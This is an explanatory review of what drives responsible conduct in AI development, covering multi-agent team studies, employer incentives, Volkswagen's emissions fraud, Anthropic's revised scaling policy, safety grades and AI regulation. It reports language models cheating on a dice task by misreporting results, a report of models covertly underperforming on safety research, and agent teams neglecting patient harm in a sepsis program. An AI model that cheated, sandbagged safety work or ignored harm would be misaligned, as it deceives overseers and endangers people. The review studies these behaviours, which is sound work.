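Köbis and colleagues also added warnings to the instructions. A general statement that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity stopped GPT-4 from cheating in most cases, but the other three models still mostly cheated in the dice game. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting the dice and came at the end of the user's message. All four models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often, but the experiment is still a reason to doubt that a sentence about "ethical AI" in a configuration file achieves much.

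A model's apparent ethical doubts can also reduce safety work, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Developers increasingly have several agents work together, and an agent that acts responsibly alone may not do so in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight coding agents. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

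In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in this scenario if missed. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The program could treat only 14 patients on that budget, so it would miss at least half of the cases. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

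Programs built by teams tended to miss more patients than programs built by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and between 1 and 5 for the two least capable. But the gap did not always grow with capability. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

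The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does less because others could act. To check, they had another model read the agents' transcripts. With Mythos Preview, single agents were more likely than teams to test the whole sepsis program, discover that it would harm patients and try to fix it, even though the researchers gave a team credit if any of its nine agents had acted. Agents in teams tended to finish their own part and treat a failure elsewhere as someone else's job, a habit researchers have also described among human product managers.

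The table shows how much better each arrangement did than an ordinary team on the sepsis task, averaged across the five models, and how much of the gain came from testing, finding harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught | Part of the gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not significant) | 74% |
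| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead and a document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The 84 percent is the drop in a single agent's advantage, from 24.1 points to 3.9, once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. This supports their explanation, but less strongly than a randomised test would. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. It was instructed not to reason backwards from the outcome, but it may still have found more neglect in runs that had gone badly. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

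The evidence for written instructions is mixed. The safety document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own part of the work, and it saved some simulated patients. But it didn't lead agents to test more, discover more harm, or check the whole program.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Making one agent responsible and letting it change any part of the code helped most, especially when the team also had a safety document.

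## How far do employers' incentives and leaders decide what developers do?

In Srinivasan and colleagues' study of teams of AI agents, the safety lead could change any part of the code. Human developers with safety concerns rarely have that much authority. Many tell researchers that they asked for time to deal with a problem but their employer put the launch first. Such accounts are too common to dismiss, but they don't settle how far employers decide what developers do.

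### What staff at AI companies report

More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams are short of staff and often have to fit their tests into the product team's timetable. Some practitioners said this left time only for superficial checks for bias. Others met resistance from senior managers when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups tend to struggle most, since they have little to spare for audits while they are trying to survive.

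In the review, 106 studies used interviews, with 27 people on average, and two were controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn how pressure reaches a developer. An engineer can explain who turned down her request, what reason he gave and why she didn't ask again. But we can't tell from interviews how much difference the pressure made, because we don't know what the same engineer would have done under another manager. Interviewees' accounts may also be unreliable, since someone who skipped a bias test has a motive to blame the deadline.

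Having many studies doesn't solve this problem, because 120 studies can share the same bias if people who are frustrated with their employers are more eager to give interviews. The studies also mostly cover the same part of the world, since only nine of the 161 included participants from Asia.

Developers' own lack of expertise may be another obstacle to responsible AI work. Deng and colleagues also count more than 120 studies in which staff lacked this expertise, even when such work was their job. Some practitioners applied every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. A company can cause this lack of expertise by refusing to pay for training, but extra time alone wouldn't keep staff from running the wrong test.

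Changes over time offer some evidence that employers' priorities matter separately from developers' awareness. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work. Later studies found much more awareness of fairness, but staff still reported that their companies gave it low priority. Documenting a system's risks had depended on self-motivated individuals, but it became more routine, and two studies found that some employers had begun to consider it when judging performance. Most of these comparisons involve different people at different companies, so they can't show that the new incentives caused the change.

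### Cheap and costly actions by product managers

Product managers decide what a team works on and prepare its products for launch, so engineers and ethics staff often see them as the people who could stop a harmful product. But the 25 product managers whom Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* thought their job was to uphold standards that more senior people had set. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already checked whether a product was responsible. An engineer may therefore leave an ethical decision to a product manager who leaves it to someone else, much as the AI agents treated a failure elsewhere in the program as another agent's job.

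The interviewees also described incentives that favoured speed. One said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

The researchers then surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs about how they used generative AI. About 80 percent reported at least one responsible practice. Smith and colleagues divided the practices into those that an individual can carry out alone with few resources and those that need money, specialists or support from other teams.

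| Practice | Category | Share who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | Cheap, individual | 46.9% |
| Asking about a model's data and limits | Cheap, individual | 38.3% |
| Documenting data and models | Cheap, individual | 30.7% |
| Taking ethics training | Costly, collective | 42.6% |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | Costly, collective | 30.4% |
| Testing for bias | Costly, collective | 30.0% |
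| Auditing AI tools | Costly, collective | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing | Costly, collective | 14.2% |

The division makes sense for privacy and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A product manager can keep customers' data out of a chatbot without asking anyone, but she can't assemble a team of testers alone. The division works less well for ethics training, which the researchers call costly because employers usually have to provide it. Yet training was the second most common practice, perhaps because it rarely delays a launch.

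Respondents also said which of four conditions existed at their workplace. The researchers estimated how each condition related to each practice, adjusting for company size and industry.

| Condition at work | Lowest odds ratio | Highest odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders committed to responsible AI | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 (privacy) | 7.06 (training) |
| A policy on generative AI | 2.20 (audits) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) |
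| Clear incentives | 1.55 (privacy and documentation) | 4.14 |

In their summary, Smith and colleagues wrongly describe the largest of these figures, an odds ratio of 14.44, as making a practice up to fourteen times more likely. If 5 percent of people without a policy do adversarial testing, their odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, which is a probability of 0.76/1.76, or about 43 percent, between eight and nine times as likely. If 20 percent of people without a policy did, the same odds ratio would give 78 percent, only about four times as likely.

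The figure is also imprecise, because only about 43 of the 303 respondents reported adversarial testing. If half of all respondents had a policy, an odds ratio of about 13 would mean that 39 of those 43 had one, and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 4.5 to 37.

The researchers found a statistically significant relationship between incentives and every practice except privacy and documentation, which both take little effort. They conclude that individuals can take some low-effort actions without any reward. That is plausible, but the odds ratio for those two practices was 1.55, while an odds ratio of 1.87 for another practice was significant. The difference between these ratios is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

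### Who influences whom?

All 32 of the odds ratios in the survey are above 1, but we would expect this whether or not good leadership and clear rules improved conduct, because the same people described both their workplace and their own actions, as in the surveys of safety climate. A product manager who cares about bias is also more likely to know that her company has a policy on it, while a less interested colleague may say there is none.

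Causation could run the other way too. A team that already does adversarial testing may persuade the company to write a policy about it, and careful people may choose employers with committed leaders. Smith and colleagues also suggest that some conditions and practices are parts of a single plan, as when a company publishes principles and sends everyone on a course about them. In that case, the principles may add nothing to the effect of the course.

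Two features of the sample limit what the survey can show about AI developers. Only about a fifth of the respondents worked in information technology, and the questions covered everyday use of tools such as ChatGPT as well as building products. (Google funded the research, although nothing in the results obviously flatters it.)

### Engineers' power and ethics staff's risks

Engineers are well paid and hard to replace, but *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns. The engineers identified these concerns themselves. They ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance and advertising. Some engineers depended on their job for money or a visa, and others had to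 convince a manager whose own targets conflicted with their concerns. The researchers concluded that teaching engineers to notice problems is not enough, and that engineers need collective power to act on them.

This conclusion fits the earlier hypothetical tester, whose warnings prevented more harm when her company listened to them than when she noticed more problems. But the engineers chose which concerns to describe, and people may remember concerns that were overruled better than ones a colleague quickly resolved.

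Some companies employ people to raise ethical concerns. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues found that these employees faced a lasting gap between their organisation's stated policy and its daily practice, known as decoupling. They had to persuade product teams one at a time, in companies that organised work around launches and measured success with numbers that ethics work seldom produces. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on.

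As a result, people who spoke up took a personal risk, which Ali and colleagues found was especially great for staff from marginalised backgrounds. An ethics specialist who delays a launch causes a visible loss this quarter, while the harm she prevents never appears in anyone's figures. A company can therefore employ very conscientious people to look for problems and still make it risky for them to report one.

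People may fail to act on their ethical principles even without a profit motive. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, including police officers, researchers and survivor-support workers. The interviewees shared a moral purpose, but their institutions and professions influenced which concerns they recognised and acted on. For instance, an investigator may judge a system by the evidence it finds, while someone who supports survivors may worry more about whom it exposes. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common such differences are.

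### Targets and dishonesty

Experiments on targets provide stronger evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers decide who gets a target. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) had students make words from sets of letters and report their own scores. They asked some students to do their best, gave others a target number of words, and paid some of those with a target each time they reached it.

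Students who missed a goal were more likely to overstate their scores than students who had only tried to do their best, even when there was no reward for reaching the goal. Those who fell just short were especially likely to overstate their scores, although the researchers had not randomly assigned how close each student came.

Later experiments suggest that the form of the incentive matters as well as its size. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* (Cadsby, Song and Tapon, 2010) compared a bonus for reaching a target with payment per word and with a contest. People with a target made the most false claims and were no more productive than the others. Welsh and Ordóñez (2014) found that a series of high goals could increase cheating by wearing down people's self-control. This effect on cheating may be real, but large replications have since cast doubt on the general idea that self-control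 runs out with use.

Niven and Healy (2016) found that specific goals led to dishonesty mainly among people who tend to make excuses for wrongdoing. This is further evidence that the effect of incentives depends on character. A company of scrupulous people could probably set harsher targets before anyone lied.

These experiments show that a target can cause dishonesty, but not how often it does so at work. The participants risked little by lying and stood to gain only a few dollars. An employee who falsifies a report can lose her job, but she also has more to gain.

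A comparable situation in AI development would be a model that narrowly fails a safety test a week before launch. A developer could rerun the test until the model passed, or decide that two of the failures didn't count, without inventing any results. Rewarding staff for finding safety problems instead would tempt them to report trivial ones.

### How Volkswagen came to cheat

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how a company can reach a dishonest result through a series of decisions, some of which staff resisted. The main source for this sequence is the statement of facts that the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017:

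- In 2006, supervisors realised that they could not build a diesel engine that met strict new American pollution limits and would also attract enough buyers. Under their direction, engineers designed the software that cut pollution only during official tests.
- That autumn, lower-level engineers objected, with their own supervisors' support. A more senior manager heard about the software at a meeting in November. He decided to continue and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.
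- Volkswagen began selling the cars in America in 2008 and advertised them as clean.
- In 2012, after parts of some cars had failed, engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road and straining their exhaust systems. They later refined the software so that it recognised tests more accurately.
- In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of emissions far above the legal limit on the road. Volkswagen staff gave regulators false explanations for more than a year.
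- In August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian regulators that the cars behaved differently during tests. The company admitted the fraud the following month.

Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. Barrett and colleagues (2015) estimated that the excess pollution in the United States alone would cause about 59 early deaths.

The engineers who objected in 2006 had noticed the problem and judged it correctly, but a manager had the authority to overrule them and did. By 2012 the immediate problem was that parts were failing, so an engineer could improve the fraud while apparently fixing a technical fault. That may help explain why 40 percent of the professionals in the ACM experiment said they would build similar software.

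In October 2015, the head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress that, to his knowledge, a couple of software engineers were responsible for the company's cheating on emissions tests. Volkswagen contradicted him in its later guilty plea. But the engineers weren't powerless, and an American court sent one of them, James Liang, to prison for his part.

A single scandal can't show how often managers overrule such objections. If engineers at another carmaker talked their manager out of the same plan in 2006, nobody outside the company would have heard of it.

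### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Deng and colleagues point out that researchers have barely studied frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general models. But these companies' leaders have published rules intended to bind themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first. It set thresholds for dangerous abilities and committed the company to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind.

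Anthropic (2026) says that the policy was partly meant to put pressure on its own organisation by making safeguards a condition of launching a model, and that this worked. It developed better filters for dangerous content to meet the standard for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and put the full set of safeguards into effect in May 2025. This is a company's assessment of itself, but it describes a plausible way for leaders to help conscientious staff. An engineer who wants another month for a safeguard is in a much stronger position if the model can't launch without it.

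In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause, mainly because of a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

The company also gave other reasons. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

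The argument about competitors depends on how much one company's pause would raise the risk from the others. Suppose, for illustration, that three companies each create a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a year, for a total of about 3 percent. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 2 percent. For the pause to make the world less safe, losing that company's research and influence would have to raise the risk from each of the other two above about 1.5 percent. That could happen, particularly if they used its methods or won over its customers with a riskier model. But Anthropic has not shown that the effect is that large, and it has a commercial interest in believing that it is.

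The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a model that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of top research teams, but cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor close to such a model can make that case and Anthropic cannot. The company also kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish nonbinding safety goals, as well as risk reports every three to six months.

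Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that the earlier pledge was weaker than many people thought, because since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Under the old policy, the company would start with strong protections and might relax them if others didn't match them. Under the revised policy, it adds the strongest protections only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

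Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise that the company would break. They also note that the old system gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force an expensive pause. The students who fell just short of a word target faced a similar temptation. Williams and Freund still worry that the company is more likely to release a dangerous model, that others will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and that Anthropic largely judges its own progress.

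Other critics care more about the broken promise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), accepts that announcing the change was better than quietly ignoring the old rule, but argues that people had relied on that rule. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the original policy was unworkable, but that Anthropic should still be held accountable for making it.

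A developer who doubts whether it is ethical to help build a dangerous technology may take the job because her employer has promised to stop in time. If the employer withdraws that promise, she has to decide again, possibly after years of friendship with her colleagues and with much of her wealth in the company's shares.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought the change showed a problem with the technology more than with the company. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he said Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models can do. By July the company had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four more times.

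### Grading companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. If four companies with different leaders did much the same thing, competition probably explains more of it than any one leader's character does. But the companies watch one another, so some may have acted only because another did first.

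The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The scores use the American grade scale, where an A is 4.0.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
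| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The companies clearly differ in what they publish and promise, but how much they differ in safety is less clear. The experts relied mainly on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and the institute says it cannot independently verify the companies' claims. It also acknowledges that focusing on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture, which is probably where good leadership would matter most.

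Companies can score higher on some indicators by being open or by agreeing with the institute. A company gains credit for completing the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement organised by the institute, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. xAI did not return the questionnaire this time, and its grade fell from D to F. It may have become less safe, but the missing questionnaire could explain part of the fall.

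The experts also chose how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and not all of them graded every area. The institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed or whether one harsh grader lowered a company's score. A difference as small as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is not meaningful.

An overall grade can also hide an important change. Anthropic got a C+ both before and after it dropped its commitment to pause, although the institute wants the company to restore that commitment and says reviewers thought such retreats had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

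## Does outside regulation change conduct?

Unlike the Future of Life Institute, which can give an AI company a failing grade, governments can inspect the company, fine it or stop it from releasing a model. The best evidence on whether these powers improve conduct comes from workplace safety and pollution, where regulators have sometimes chosen at random whom to inspect. Random inspections seem to have prevented some injuries, and changing who paid pollution auditors made them report much more honestly. There is far less evidence on AI laws, and the most closely studied one has had little visible effect.

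### Random safety inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries afterwards and 26 percent lower injury costs. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

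The random choice matters because inspectors often visit a firm after a serious accident, and injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway. The researchers also used insurance claims instead of the firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often tell firms to keep better records, so an inspection can raise the number of injuries in the logs while the real number falls.

The study can't show why injuries fell. Levine suggests that firms may have fixed the faults inspectors cited, learned from the inspectors, or paid more attention to safety.

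The study is also less like a clinical trial than its title suggests. The researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the draw, so they chose the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. The US Department of Labor's review therefore classes the study as nonexperimental and rates its evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

The same researchers later studied a federal inspection lottery that covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, and this time they knew who had taken part. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, workplaces that the lottery selected had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over about four years (p = .07). That p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 6 percent fewer injuries to no change.

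The 3 percent figure understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the workplaces selected for inspection were never inspected, and about a quarter of those not selected were inspected within three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection led to 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years. But the 3 percent figure is harder to dismiss, because the researchers committed in advance to the analysis that produced it.

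Other evaluations of the same federal programme have produced conflicting results. Cave, Dieterle and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of OSHA's SST Program Using a Randomized Controlled Trial Design*, found no significant effect in a trial with 2,520 worksites, though the trial lacked the statistical power to detect a modest one. They also found no significant effect when they compared worksites just above and below the injury rate that triggered enforcement. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared worksites on either side of a similar cut-off and found that inspections reduced serious injuries.

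One more inspection therefore seems to reduce injuries by between zero and a tenth. The studies measured the effect of an extra visit, not of having safety laws, because the uninspected workplaces had to obey the same laws and could have been inspected at any time. The advisers' ethics exam apparently had a larger effect, cutting misconduct by a quarter, but regulators wrote that exam, so it was also a form of outside regulation.

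### Who pays the auditor

Regulators often rely on private auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Since 1996, many of the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire auditors on these terms. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

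Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
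- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary of the experiment, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 percent actually did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent.

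Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 that took part in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the new system. A firm could have sent different staff to the two groups of plants, and the most direct test of the difference within firms was imprecise (p = .12). Even so, few studies come closer to holding character constant while changing the incentives.

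Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group reduces that figure to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the result as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants, but the fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

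The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. Honest reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

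The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeats the measurements.

3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but had not introduced the repeat measurements by 2019. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Gujarat's actual system works. Two other states considered similar reforms but continued to let plants certify themselves.

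More inspections don't necessarily help either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a parallel experiment in which extra visits, assigned at random, doubled the inspection rate at some plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers estimated that inspections cut pollution three times as much when the regulator chose which plants to visit as when the same number were assigned at random, because the regulator chose the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Johnson and colleagues similarly estimated that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries in the American programme.

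The Gujarat experiment is relevant to AI because AI companies often choose their outside evaluators. Deng and colleagues argue that evaluations a company commissions are not truly independent, since the company controls the terms. A regulator could instead assign evaluators from an approved list, pay them from a levy on the industry, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. This would work best for tests with a clear result, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer system. Two honest teams may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers, so conflicting reports would not show that either team had cheated.

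### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law mainly requires employers to have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use it.

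The audit calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent).

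These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

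The same discretion may explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Suppose 100 employers test their tools and 40 get lower ratios. If those 40 decide that the law doesn't apply to them, the public sees 60 audits and no sign of bias. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. And an employer whose audit does reveal bias can comply with the law by publishing the result, without fixing the tool.

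Later checks suggest that enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement ineffective. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Only three of the state auditors' 12 test calls to the city's helpline reached the right agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found 17 potential problems.

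According to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. A complaint-based system is badly suited to this problem because applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists.

None of this evidence measures bias in hiring. Some employers may have improved or abandoned a tool because of the law. A search of their websites would not show this, and a regulator can't find it out either if it can't tell which employers the law covers.

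### Voluntary promises by AI companies

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary AI commitments to the White House, such as testing their systems before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent.

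Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. They averaged 17 percent on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero on security may have had good security and said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. The study also didn't compare these companies with similar ones that had promised nothing, so it can't show whether the promises changed what anyone did. It does show that outsiders often can't check whether a company has kept its word.

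A binding duty can solve that problem if someone has the power to demand evidence and the skill to understand it. Local Law 144 was binding, but in practice New York City learned little more about most employers than it would have from voluntary promises like those made to the White House.

### What the new AI laws require

Three laws now place duties on the companies that develop the most capable models. The table gives their main terms as of December 2026.

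| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | General models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks and protect models from theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new model | Publish and follow a safety framework |
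| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The European law is the most demanding. It requires companies to reduce risks as well as describe them, and the European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to withdraw it. Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign.

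The American laws mostly make a company's own safety framework legally binding. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and it protects some staff who report serious dangers. But it sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law did not require Anthropic to keep its pledge to pause.

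A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but at most $1 million, or about ten minutes' revenue, for a first violation in California or New York. A company that cares about its reputation may still want to avoid being the first to break such a law.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these laws has reduced harm. The RAISE Act has not taken effect, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers only four months ago. Researchers can already count published frameworks and incident reports, but these counts don't measure harm directly. A rise in reported incidents could mean that more incidents are happening or that developers are disclosing more of them.

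A good comparison group will also be hard to find. The workplace studies had thousands of worksites, so researchers could compare those just above a cut-off with those just below. California's $500 million threshold is a similar cut-off, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. These companies sell much the same models everywhere, so a developer that improves its testing to satisfy EU regulators will probably improve it for customers in Texas too. That would be good for safety, but it would make the law's effect harder to detect.

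### American control over releases in 2026

No US federal law requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (*Lawfare*, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

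These events show that a government can force a company to withdraw a frontier model from the market within days. No petition, code of ethics or safety index has done anything comparable. But a forced withdrawal makes the world safer only if it prevents some harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that people were using the two models for ten serious cyberattacks a week. If eight of the ten attackers switched to another company's model, the withdrawal prevented two attacks a week while it lasted. If the models then came back unchanged, some of the remaining attackers may have only delayed their attacks. The withdrawal would have achieved much more if Anthropic had used the 19 days to fix a dangerous fault, or if the episode had persuaded other companies to test more carefully. It could also have done harm, for instance by depriving defenders of a tool for finding security flaws.

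To tell which of these is closest to the truth, outsiders would need to know what the government found and what changed before the models returned. *The Information* reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was withholding information about the framework.

Discretion can help a regulator. Gujarat's regulator did better when it chose which plants to inspect than when they were chosen by lottery. But researchers could establish this only because somebody had measured the pollution. If officials can hold back an AI model for undisclosed reasons, they may be stopping the most dangerous models or favouring some companies over others.

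### How law helps staff inside companies

Law can also affect conduct before anyone enforces it. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff who wanted time or money for responsible AI work often told managers that the company would need the work to comply with the law. Both existing rules, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and laws that had not yet taken effect helped them make this case. The argument worked particularly well in companies that had strong legal departments.

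Developers' priorities fit this account. In the four surveys that compared concerns, practitioners consistently ranked privacy first, the area with the most established law. European practitioners were also more aware of responsible AI than others, and they often credited the GDPR. Other differences between countries could explain part of that gap in awareness, but it is hard to see why developers would care so much more about privacy than about fairness without the law's influence.

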